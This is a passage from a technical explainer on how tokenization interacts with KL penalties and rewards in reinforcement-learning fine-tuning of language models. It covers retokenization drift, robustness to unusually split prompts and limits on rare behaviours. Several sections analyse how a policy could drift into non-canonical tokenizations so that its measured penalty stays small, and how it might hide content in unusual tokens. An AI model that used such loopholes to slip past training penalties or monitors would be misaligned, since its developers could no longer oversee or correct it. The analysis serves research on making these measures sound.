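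These values of ρ are small, but differences that share a direction add up over many batches. The shared part of the total outweighs the random part once the number of batches exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 8 at ρ = 0.145 and 40 at ρ = 0.026. This calculation applies to batches at a single checkpoint. At two later checkpoints ρ was still above 0.09 for the largest share of splits, but Dong and Qin did not test whether the direction had stayed the same. If the direction changes during training, the differences may still cancel.

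The shared direction also suggests that *R* would be higher in real training, which uses larger batches. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the random variation between batches but not the shared effect of tokenization. Dong and Qin predict that *R* would double at about 158 rollouts per batch for the earliest-token splits, but they have not tested this.

### Can the trainer correct for it with weights?

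Trainers already multiply updates by weights, for example to correct for rollouts from an older copy of the policy. The vLLM post argues that such token-by-token weights can't correct retokenization drift. Dong and Qin prove a similar result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables.

In an invented example, two policies start with the same probabilities for the four possible strings: 0.3 for aa, 0.4 for ab, 0.2 for ba and 0.1 for bb. One policy uses a coarse tokenizer that treats each string as one token, so it has a single table with four entries. The other uses a fine tokenizer with one token per letter, so it has one table for the first letter, another for the letter after "a" and a third for the letter after "b".

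Now the policy samples "ab", and the trainer takes a gradient step. In each table the step visits, it raises the score of the sampled token and lowers every entry's score in proportion to that entry's probability. Under the coarse tokenizer, with a weight λ on the step, the scores of "ba" and "bb" fall by 0.2λ and 0.1λ, so

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\bigl(\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\bigr)=-0.1\,\lambda.$$

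With λ = 1, "ba" goes from 2 times as likely as "bb" to about 1.81 times as likely. Under the fine tokenizer, the step changes the tables for the first letter and for the letter after "a", but not the table for the letter after "b", so "ba" stays exactly twice as likely as "bb", whatever the weights.

The two results can agree only if λ is zero, which means the coarse policy doesn't change. The fine policy can't change either, because a nonzero weight on its first-letter step would change how often strings begin with "a", and a nonzero weight on the next step would change how often "b" follows "a". So the two tokenizations agree only when all the weights are zero, except when "ba" and "bb" are equally likely. A weighting rule that varies smoothly and works for every starting distribution must be zero even in that case.

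The proof holds however a trainer calculates its weights, so it also covers many KL penalties, although Dong and Qin's own objectives have none. Subtracting a penalty from the reward changes the advantage, which is part of the weight. With k1, k2 or k3 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability times some number, and that number is also a weight. So none of these penalties can make the two tokenizations agree in this model.

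A neural network shares parameters across contexts instead of keeping a separate table for each, so training on one tokenization may also change the others. The proof therefore does not exclude a weighting that works for a network. For networks, the only evidence is from experiments, in which the five objectives failed to remove the difference.

### Does it change how well the model ends up?

An update can change a lot without making the final model better or worse. Dong and Qin tested this with 18 pairs of training runs on the GSM8K maths problems, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both runs in a pair used the same 768 rollouts, sampled once at the start, and took 300 updates in the same order. One run, the canonical arm, trained on the tokens as sampled, and the other trained on the same rollouts with a tenth of the tokens split.

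The canonical arm finished with higher accuracy in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The count suggests a real tendency, since a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if each arm were equally likely to win. The size of the effect is much less certain and could be zero. Training on this task is also very noisy. In 16 other pairs, Dong and Qin used the sampled tokens in both runs and changed only the batch order, and the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

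Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gives a clearer answer. It excludes any pair in which the canonical arm ended below 10% accuracy. Removing the two such pairs raises the average lead to 2.9 points and moves the interval to between 1.0 and 4.6, so the preregistered conclusion is that re-encoding lowers accuracy. Dong and Qin nevertheless give priority to the result for all 18 pairs. They are right to, because the rule discards pairs where the canonical arm did badly, which are the ones it is most likely to have lost, and it did lose both of the excluded pairs.

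In their earlier runs, the canonical arm also finished ahead in 82 of 112 comparisons, behind in 25 and tied in 5. But those runs mix tasks, objectives and shares of split tokens, and Dong and Qin did not plan them as a test. Neither set of runs shows what happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps sampling new rollouts as it changes.

### What follows for a re-encoded penalty?

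Dong and Qin's splitting experiments changed far more tokens than re-encoding does. They split at least 3% of tokens, whereas re-encoding changed at most 0.08% in their audit, mostly by merging tokens instead of splitting them. They also tried to test merges, but the rollouts had so few places to merge that only 0.05% of the tokens could be changed. The effect per changed token was of the same order as for splits, which is reassuring but weak evidence. They caution against extending their curves below the smallest share of tokens they tested.

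*R* also cannot be used to estimate the error in a KL penalty. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference, so both models give any token sequence the same probability. The log-ratio is therefore zero on both the sampled and the re-encoded tokens, and the penalty is correct whichever the trainer uses. A penalty computed on re-encoded tokens becomes inaccurate only once the policy differs from the reference. The part of the update that comes from the reward, however, is wrong from the first step if the trainer uses re-encoded tokens.

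With the k1 estimator, its inaccuracy is easy to break down. Re-encoding leaves canonical rollouts as they are, so only the others contribute:

$$\text{token-sequence KL}-\text{re-encoded KL score}=f\times d,$$

where *f* is the fraction of rollouts that re-encoding changes, and *d* is the average amount by which the log-ratio on the sampled tokens exceeds the log-ratio on the re-encoded ones, over those rollouts. In the earlier example with strings A and B, *f* was about 0.5 and *d* about 6.1, which accounts for the whole gap between the KL of 2.70 and the score of −0.35. At the highest rate in Dong and Qin's audit, 5.2% of rollouts, a *d* of 2 nats would put the score only 0.1 nats below the KL. At the rate of one rollout in 2,048 that they found for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K without a chat template, even a *d* of 20 nats would lower the score by just 0.01.

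A trainer can measure this gap directly by keeping the token IDs for a sample of rollouts and scoring them both ways. Dong and Qin's audit can't replace that measurement, because they sampled its rollouts from the models before the experiment's training began. If training makes a policy write more non-canonical tokens than its reference does, both *f* and *d* can grow.

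## Does training give a policy any reason to drift into other tokenizations?

Training gives a policy no reason to drift into other tokenizations if the reward depends only on the text and the trainer computes the penalty on the sampled tokens. The optimal policy then uses the possible tokenizations of each string in the same proportions as the reference model, because any other proportions would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. This argument can fail when the trainer computes the penalty on re-encoded text, when the reward depends on the number of tokens, or when an unusual tokenization makes the task easier for the network. No published experiment appears to show a policy drifting into unusual tokenizations while its measured penalty stays small.

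### The best policy keeps the reference's tokenizations

Fix one prompt. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{N},\qquad N=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*N* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it after control theorists had derived it in the 2000s. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *N*, and substitute this into the objective:

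$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log N-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximum.

Now suppose that the reward depends only on the string *s* that *y* decodes to. All tokenizations of *s* then have the same factor *e*<sup>*r*(*s*)/β</sup>. Summing over them gives the probability of the string, and dividing by that sum cancels the factor:

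$$\bar\pi^*(s)=\frac{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}}{N},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s).$$

The tokenization term is therefore zero, and the token-sequence KL equals the string KL. In the earlier example, the reference writes the unacceptable answer B 1% of the time, and 90% of those responses are canonical. If a faulty scorer gives B one point more than A and β is 0.2, the best policy writes B 60% of the time. The text changes a lot, but 90% of the B responses are still canonical.

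The objective also gives a policy far from the optimum no reason to drift. If we keep how often any policy produces each string but split each string among its tokenizations as the reference does, the reward and the string KL stay the same and the tokenization term falls to zero. The objective therefore rises by β times the term's previous value.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

Real training may stop far from the optimum, and many recent recipes set β to zero, which removes the cost of drifting. Consider a simple model with one adjustable score for each whole token sequence and a softmax over the scores. A step along the exact gradient of the average reward, with learning rate η, changes the relative probability of two tokenizations *y* and *y*′ of the same string by

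$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\eta\,\bigl(r(s)-\bar r\bigr)\bigl(\pi(y)-\pi(y')\bigr),$$

where *r̄* is the policy's average reward. If the string earns more than average, its more common tokenization gains on the rarer one. That is usually the canonical one, so training without a penalty should make successful text more canonical. The exceptions are words such as "Hypnopaturist", for which Gemma already prefers a non-canonical split.

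*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a more extreme version of this when the reward is 0 or 1 and β is small. The ideal optimum keeps the reference's whole variety of correct answers, but a network may be unable to represent it. The network can easily give high probability to one token at each position, so training tends to collapse onto a few correct outputs. The collapsed policy uses one tokenization for each of these outputs, most likely the one that was already common.

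### When the trainer computes the penalty on re-encoded text

The results here follow from the formulas, and no one seems to have tested them on a trained model. Suppose first that a trainer applies the reward to the tokens the policy sampled, but decodes each response and encodes it again to compute the penalty. With the k1 estimator, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\pi}\left[r(s)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_s)}\right],$$

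where *c*<sub>*s*</sub> is the canonical tokenization of *s*. This objective has no upper limit. Suppose both models always write "the", and the reference uses the single token 99% of the time. If the policy reduces that to one time in a million and otherwise writes "t" + "he", the re-encoded KL score is −13.8 nats. With β at 0.1, this adds 1.38 points to the objective. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 0.23 points, and the text never changes.

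Whether training would push the policy towards other tokenizations depends on where the trainer puts the penalty. If k1 is in the reward, every tokenization of a string gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly favour one over another. With "the" as the only possible string, the average update is zero. With several strings, drift could reinforce itself. A string whose canonical form has become rarer than under the reference gets a bonus, and the trainer credits that bonus to the tokens the policy sampled, which are increasingly non-canonical. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every bonus is zero at first and something else would have to start the drift.

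If k1 is in the loss, the update pushes the policy towards non-canonical tokenizations. On re-encoded tokens, the gradient of k1 no longer averages to zero, because the trainer lowers the probability of the canonical form whichever form the policy sampled. In the example of "the", the push is proportional to the policy's non-canonical share, so it is weak when that share is 1% and grows as the policy drifts.

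The k3 estimator is never negative, which rules out an unlimited gain. It still leaves an incentive to drift. Take the example with A and B again, and let B earn 0.1 points more than A, with β also at 0.1. If the trainer scores the sampled tokens, the best policy raises B only from 1% to 2.7%. With k3 on re-encoded text, B costs nothing as long as its canonical form keeps its original probability of 0.009, however common the non-canonical form becomes. The only cost comes from writing A less often. If *m* is the probability of A, which the best policy always writes canonically, that cost in nats is

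$$0.98-m+m\log\frac{m}{0.98}.$$

The objective is highest at *m* = 0.98/*e*, or 0.36, so the best policy writes B 64% of the time, almost always in non-canonical form. The trainer measures a KL of 0.26 nats, but the true token-sequence KL is 3.7 nats. With k3 in the loss, updates would at least start moving toward this policy, because the reward raises the probability of both forms of B while the penalty restrains only the canonical one.

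None of the training systems described in the previous section works this way. A trainer could work this way if it kept the token IDs but got its KL from a separate service that accepts only text. The systems that re-encode lose the sampled IDs before they compute anything, so the reward and the penalty both apply to the re-encoded tokens.

The loophole exists in principle for these systems too, since the score is the same, but the update mostly doesn't push the policy toward it. When the policy writes a good answer as "t" + "he", the trainer raises the probability of "the". A penalty in the reward now corrects itself as well, because when a canonical form becomes too rare, its string gets a bonus that makes the form more common. But k1 in the loss still lowers the probability of the canonical form of everything the policy writes.

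When the policy writes a bad answer, B, in non-canonical form and gets a low reward, the trainer lowers the probability of B's canonical form instead. In a model with a separate score for each sequence, the non-canonical form keeps its score and becomes rarer only because A takes up more of the total probability. B would then become less common overall, but a growing share of the remaining B responses would be non-canonical. In a real network the two forms share parameters, so lowering the probability of one may also lower the other's.

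### When the reward counts tokens

Some rewards depend on more than the text. Suppose a trainer subtracts a length penalty of λ points for every token. For two tokenizations of the same string, the text reward cancels but the length penalty doesn't:

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda|y|/\beta},$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. Each extra token divides a tokenization's relative probability by *e*<sup>λ/β</sup>. If λ and β are both 0.001, that is a factor of 2.7, and the share of "t" + "he" falls from 1% to 0.4%.

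This pressure usually favours the canonical form, because the encoder merges tokens wherever its rules allow. In Dong and Qin's audit, the encoder produced more tokens than the model had written in only 8 of the 274 places where the two differed. A reward for longer responses would have the opposite effect. With the same β, a bonus of 0.005 points per token would raise the share of "t" + "he" to 60%. A penalty measured on the sampled tokens would come to 2.1 nats for this single word, so the drift would at least show up in the trainer's logs.

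A trainer can also introduce a length preference unintentionally. The original GRPO does so by dividing by response length. Suppose a policy writes the same sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28. If the sentence is correct, the update pushes each token's probability up about 8% more strongly in the shorter version. If it is wrong, the update pushes each token's probability down less strongly in the longer version. The objective therefore slightly favours short tokenizations of good answers and long tokenizations of bad ones, although the reward depends only on the text.

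### When an unusual split makes the task easier

The proof of the optimum lets the policy be any probability distribution, so it assumes a model can write a correct answer equally well in any tokenization. A real network may not be able to, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the size of the tokens determines how much of the answer it must work out in each step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separates the tokenization of a model's input from that of its output, and finds that the output tokenization is what affects performance.

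Brendan Long built a small model that shows how this could matter, and described it in a comment on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on alternative tokenizations. The model adds three-digit numbers. It is too small to compute a sum in one step, but it can do so by writing one digit at a time. The canonical tokenization of a three-digit answer is a single token, so decoding and re-encoding the output makes it look as though the model produced the whole answer in one step, which it could not have done.

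Long trained the model directly to write this way, which shows that such a policy can exist, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. A penalty on the sampled tokens would apply to the unusual digits, but a small penalty might not prevent them. If the reference writes an answer digit by digit once in 1,000 times, doing so every time adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. With a reward of one point for a correct answer and β at 0.1, the habit increases the reward after the penalty only if it raises accuracy by more than 69 percentage points. With β at 0.001, accuracy needs to rise by only more than 0.7 points.

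The policy would also have to sample the unusual split before training could reinforce it, and with top-*p* sampling it may never produce a digit-by-digit answer. Many models couldn't improve at arithmetic this way, because their vocabularies, like Qwen2.5's, already make every digit its own token.

### Language drift is a different problem

Models trained with RLVR sometimes write reasoning that is hard to follow, with odd grammar, shifted word meanings or mixed languages. Researchers call this language drift. Unlike a change of tokenization, it alters the text, so a reader can see it and it contributes to the string KL.

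The two have a similar cause, however, because a program that checks only the final answer ignores both the wording of the reasoning and its tokenization. By the same derivation as above, the best policy under a KL penalty would keep the reference's distribution over reasoning among responses that end in a given answer. Developers observe language drift anyway, so it is unwise to rely on the optimum alone. Their penalty may be small or absent, and new ways of writing may help a network reach answers that it otherwise could not.

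Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a reward for correct answers permits unlimited language drift, while supervised fine-tuning on example responses limits it. Their model of RLVR includes no KL penalty and requires only that the average reward never falls. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reachable reward. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because they measure drift as the KL from human writing to the model, which becomes infinite if the model stops giving an answer that people sometimes give. A model could therefore have unlimited drift by this measure while its reasoning remained readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model's answers became correct while its faulty reasoning stayed the same, the words in that reasoning would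 have changed their meaning.

Their experiments are more informative about practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, running RLVR and supervised fine-tuning five times each per model. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

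Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. The Qwen base model already solved many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their accuracy, which suggests they had to find new behaviour. That would fit the idea that drift occurs when it helps a network do something new, but the evidence comes from three small models and one set of problems. The supervised models also learned from worked solutions, which should make their reasoning easier to read.

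### Has anyone seen tokenization drift in training?

Research on how tokenization behaviour changes over post-training is mostly about reading. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tests OLMo-2 7B at each stage of its training on programming problems whose prompts are split into tokens in unusual ways. The model's success rate rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, and the final RLVR stage added little. Zheng and colleagues also trace most of the improvement to supervised fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether RLVR changes how often a model writes non-canonical tokenizations.

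*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* also covers writing, and suggests that reinforcement learning suppresses unusual splits because common algorithms make a policy's output less varied, as the simple model above also predicts. In its preliminary experiments, each non-canonical token raised the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, so drift could grow within a response. Other disturbances to the context can have similar effects, so the cause may be that the model becomes less certain in general.

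Models can also produce unusual splits on request. When Long asked several models to write "key" immediately followed by "board", they wrote two tokens instead of the single token for "keyboard". A policy could therefore learn to use such splits if something rewarded them. But the agenda reports no known evidence that models use unusual splits for hidden computation, apart from some examples in which an unusually split prompt changed the result.

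No one appears to have demonstrated the case that would matter most for KL penalties, in which a policy moves into non-canonical tokenizations during training and changes its text while the measured penalty stays small. Long has proposed testing whether a model learns to hide something in other tokens when reinforcement learning penalizes it in canonically tokenized text. Developers could look for this drift in ordinary runs by re-encoding the text of a sample of rollouts at each checkpoint and logging how many come back with different tokens.

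## Does a model behave the same when its prompt is split into different tokens?

Instruction-tuned models usually understand a prompt however it is split into tokens, but they answer less accurately when the split is unusual, and much less accurately in some languages. A KL penalty doesn't limit how far the policy's answers to unusually split prompts can move, because trainers encode every training prompt canonically and measure the divergence only on those encodings.

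### What the average over prompts leaves out

Each prompt *x* in the training collection is a token sequence, not a string. The KL that a trainer measures is an average over these sequences:

$$\bar K=\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where 𝒟(*x*) is the share of the collection that consists of *x*. As noted earlier, this average limits the divergence on each prompt in the collection, but only weakly on rare ones:

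$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\frac{\bar K}{\mathcal{D}(x)}\qquad\text{if }\mathcal{D}(x)>0.$$

At 𝒟(*x*) = 0 the limit disappears. The prompt's term is then zero times its KL, which is zero however large the KL is.

Even when a string appears in the collection many times, its canonical tokenization gets all of its weight. Suppose the policy answers the canonically tokenized prompt exactly as the reference does, but after another split of the same prompt it always answers "Yes", which the reference does one time in a million. The KL after that split is 13.8 nats, but the measured average is still zero because the split has zero weight.

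A trainer can add prompts about a topic that is missing from the collection, but adding prompts doesn't supply non-canonical sequences, because the encoder turns every prompt into a canonical one.

If training uses only the canonical split of each prompt, it could change the policy's answers to other splits without any penalty, or fail to change them when it should. Only the second failure could happen in a simple model with a separate table for each token sequence. Updates would never change the tables for other splits, so the policy would keep answering them as the reference does. A neural network shares parameters between prompts, so training on canonical prompts also changes its answers to other splits. Experiments are needed to measure how much they change.

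### How well do models read unusual splits?

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 of them multiple-choice and 9 with short written answers. They gave each model the same prompts in three tokenizations: the canonical one, a random one that broke canonical tokens into smaller pieces, and one with a separate token for every character. The models had no extra training to handle the non-canonical tokenizations. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

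| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that scored higher with the canonical tokenization also kept more of their score when the prompt was split differently, and finer splits generally lowered scores more. On GSM8K maths problems, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.3% to 81.2% and OLMo's from 73.9% to 50.8%.

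These percentages overstate how much performance the weakest model kept, because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On the easier of two sets of science questions, most of which have four options, OLMo's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with character-level prompts. It kept 43% of its score but only about 19% of its margin over guessing.

Some unusual splits improve accuracy. Zheng and colleagues looked for tasks where the canonical tokenization obscures useful information, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. Splitting the prompt into individual characters raised the model's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

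The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's encoder groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0", and the same position in a group can stand for tens in one number and hundreds in another. Grouping from the right gives "1" + "000" + "000", so the groups line up with the thousands and millions. This change alone raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, even though the text of the question was the same.

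Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how models read prompts split into single characters. They compared the network's internal state at each layer with the vectors it uses to represent its vocabulary, and checked whether the prompt's canonical tokens were among the closest matches. At the best layer, 51% to 97% of the canonical tokens were among them, depending on the model and the benchmark, so the network had partly rebuilt the words from their letters. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the rebuilt words from the early layers onwards, but changed little when they removed them only from late layers.

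The amount of rebuilding doesn't predict robustness across model families, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered 51% to 55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on character-level prompts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered 56% to 71% and lost 31 to 36 points. Timing may matter more, since the Llama model recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others too late to be useful.

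### Where does the robustness come from?

A model's ability to recognize the same text in different tokens develops partly in pretraining. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B a passage in a random tokenization, told it that an identical text followed, and measured how well it predicted the canonical version. The first copy reduced the instruction-tuned model's average surprisal (negative log-probability) from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06, equivalent to raising the typical next token's probability from about 8% to about 94%. In checkpoints from pretraining, the first copy helped more as training went on, although the model was learning only from canonically tokenized text.

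The network's internal states also converge only partially. Jain and colleagues compared the state at the end of a prompt with the state at the end of the same prompt split randomly into different tokens. During pretraining, the two states moved closer together in the early and middle layers but never coincided, and in the final layer the average difference grew.

A model can understand a split prompt and still answer it badly. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have had only pretraining, respond to prompts split into characters with text like "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words these models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words.

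To find out why supervised fine-tuning on example conversations fixes most of this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and scored its spelling by the same measure. The model scored 79% after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% when they joined each instruction directly to its response without markers, and 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the conversations with single passages split in two. To score well, the model needed both a real change of speaker and a marker showing where it happened.

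Their explanation is that models mistake unusual splits for misspellings. Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly more than 90% of the time, with or without instruction tuning. But both versions did little better than chance when asked which of two words was misspelled if the other was only split unusually. A base model continues a text in the style it finds, errors included, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user spells.

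If the reference model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, the policy starts out with the same robustness to unusual splits. Some RLVR runs start from a base model instead, and then the reference itself may write nonsense after an unusual split, so staying close to it on such prompts would not protect the policy.

Even after this training, the symmetry is only approximate. Jain and colleagues tested models on programming problems, always having the model pick its most probable next token. A model that ignored tokenization would have written the same program for every split, but the programs varied. On average the splits made failure more likely, though the model solved a few problems only from a split prompt and never in ordinary sampling from the canonical one. Random typos hurt performance less than random splits, even though only the typos change the text. The typos appeared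 only in the task description, which may explain some of the difference.

### Where does it fail?

Most of this evidence is in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average relative loss in score.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
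|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits hurt Llama 3.1 about twice as much in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests as in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where the loss was 12%. Language may not explain the whole increase, because the tasks also differ and Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all tokenizations of a text, including those that cross canonical token boundaries.

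The two studies also differ on which tasks are affected most. Zheng and colleagues found that performance dropped less on short written answers than on multiple-choice answers. They suggested that a model which writes its answer in canonical tokens soon has some normal context to rely on. In the multilingual study, performance dropped more on the short-answer tasks for all three models. Only two of the six tasks called for short answers, so the pattern may reflect those two tasks in particular.

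Ghosh and Jyothi connect the losses to fragmentation, the number of tokens the encoder uses per word. English questions with more fragmented canonical tokenizations were more likely to be answered incorrectly after a random split. The relationship had the same direction in Chinese, Basque and Italian, but was much weaker in Basque and Italian.

Longer prompts don't fully explain the losses. Even when the splits had at most 5% more tokens than the canonical form, accuracy on science questions fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages. It fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English. Larger models did somewhat better. On multilingual maths problems, the loss was 21% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 16% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

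Evidence from supervised fine-tuning suggests that behaviour learned on canonical prompts partly carries over to other splits. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned word puzzles from canonical text solved 94.0% of them in canonical form and 64.2% after random splits. The puzzles are about letters within words, which may make them unusually sensitive to tokenization. Training on varied splits removed most of the drop in accuracy.

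Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on canonically tokenized English science questions and tested it in all the languages in their study. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on canonical prompts, 1.8 on randomly split prompts and 1.7 on character-level prompts, so a little under two-thirds of the gain carried over to the other tokenizations. Refusals learned in post-training do not always carry over to other tokenizations of the same request.

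None of these studies measured the KL between a policy and its reference after a prompt with non-canonical tokenization. Accuracy is a poor substitute, since two models can score the same and still write very different text. A trainer could measure the KL by splitting a sample of the training prompts into tokens at random, letting the policy respond and averaging the log-ratios on the sampled tokens.

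### Who can choose the tokens?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can give it any sequence of token IDs. Users of a text-only interface can only send a string, which the provider's encoder always turns into the canonical sequence.

Encoding all incoming text canonically therefore closes this route. A provider whose interface accepts token IDs can get the same protection by decoding them and encoding the result:

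$$x\;\mapsto\;\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(x)).$$

This step replaces every tokenization of a text with the canonical one and leaves the text unchanged. The provider's prompts then have the same form as the training prompts, so the penalty covers them to the extent that the training collection covers their text. Texts that are rare in the collection or missing from it are still a problem. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce this step, but people who have the weights can also retrain the model, so choosing the tokenization gives them little extra control.

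Even when a prompt is encoded canonically, the prompt and response together can be non-canonical. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". The encoder splits the last word into "process" + "in". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training data, "processing" was always a single token, so "g" never followed "process" + "in", and the model learned to predict something else after that split.

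This can happen even when a prompt ends with a complete word, because in Chinese, German compounds and code, tokens often run past the end of a word or symbol. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. When the start ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 93.9% of the time in Chinese and 88.5% in code. When it ended at the end of a word or symbol but inside a token, the rates were 15.4% and 5.1%.

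Larger models did no better, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text. Chat formats avoid this by putting a marker between the prompt and the response, so the problem mainly affects tools that continue a user's text directly, such as code completion.

### When the model writes the unusual split itself

Encoding the prompt canonically does not guarantee that the model will write canonical tokens. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one, so after a non-canonical split, the model writes the rest of its response in a context that ordinary pretraining never included.

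The "processin" example suggests that such a split can change the text as well as its tokenization. If a model generates "process" + "in" itself, what it learned in training still makes "g" less likely to follow, so it may write a different word or a misspelling. The harm seems small in most cases. Chatzi and colleagues took responses from two open models at the point where they became non-canonical and sampled new continuations, either normally or with only canonical tokens allowed. On maths problems in German, Llama was right 37% of the time either way, and Qwen was right 63% of the time with normal sampling and 62% with the restriction.

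A model usually repeats the split when the same word comes up again. An unusual split in the user's prompt has less influence. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models consistently answered such prompts in canonical tokens. This may be because the marker between the turns separates the response from what look like the user's spelling mistakes.

A penalty on the sampled tokens covers contexts that the policy creates itself, because they occur in the rollouts, but it constrains them only weakly when they are rare. If a fraction *f* of responses contains a non-canonical split, the divergence after the split, averaged over those responses, is at most the average KL per response divided by *f*. The highest rate in Dong and Qin's audit was 5.2% of rollouts, which gives a limit of about 19 nats if the average KL is 1 nat per response. For Qwen3-8B, with one such rollout in 2,048,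 the limit is 2,048 nats, which is no constraint in practice.

In a conversation with several turns, the model's unusual splits stay in its context only if the serving software stores token IDs. Re-encoding the history from text removes those splits. If a developer preserves token IDs in training but deploys the model behind a text-only interface, the model's earlier words are therefore split into tokens differently in deployment, and a KL measured in training doesn't account for that change.

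## If the string KL is small, is behaviour constrained?

The KL constrains behaviour only if it is small for the whole response and the reference model rarely shows the behaviour. A total of 0.01 nats keeps a rare behaviour rare. With a total of 5 nats, a behaviour that appears in 1 in 10,000 of the reference's responses can appear in most of the policy's. Tokenization doesn't affect this, so we can assume for now that both models write only canonical tokens and the token-sequence KL equals the string KL.

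### How common can a rare behaviour become?

Take any behaviour that a reader could recognize in the text, such as giving dangerous instructions. Suppose the reference shows it with probability *q* and the policy with probability *p*. As with the earlier example of a classifier for harmful responses, the KL between these two rates is at most the string KL, *K*:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;K.$$

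The largest *p* that satisfies this is the limit on the behaviour. For *q* = 0.0001 and *K* = 5, the limit is 0.615, where the left side is 5.367 − 0.367 = 5. For the same *q* and *K* = 0.01, the limit is 0.0038. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Rate under the reference | *K* = 0.01 | *K* = 0.1 | *K* = 1 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.3% | 16% | 61.5% |
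| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |

A policy can reach these limits exactly, but only by multiplying the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by one common factor and scaling down all other responses by another. The best policy under a KL penalty has this form if the scorer mistakenly gives one point for the behaviour and nothing for anything else. With β at about 0.103, that policy shows the 1-in-10,000 behaviour 61.5% of the time.

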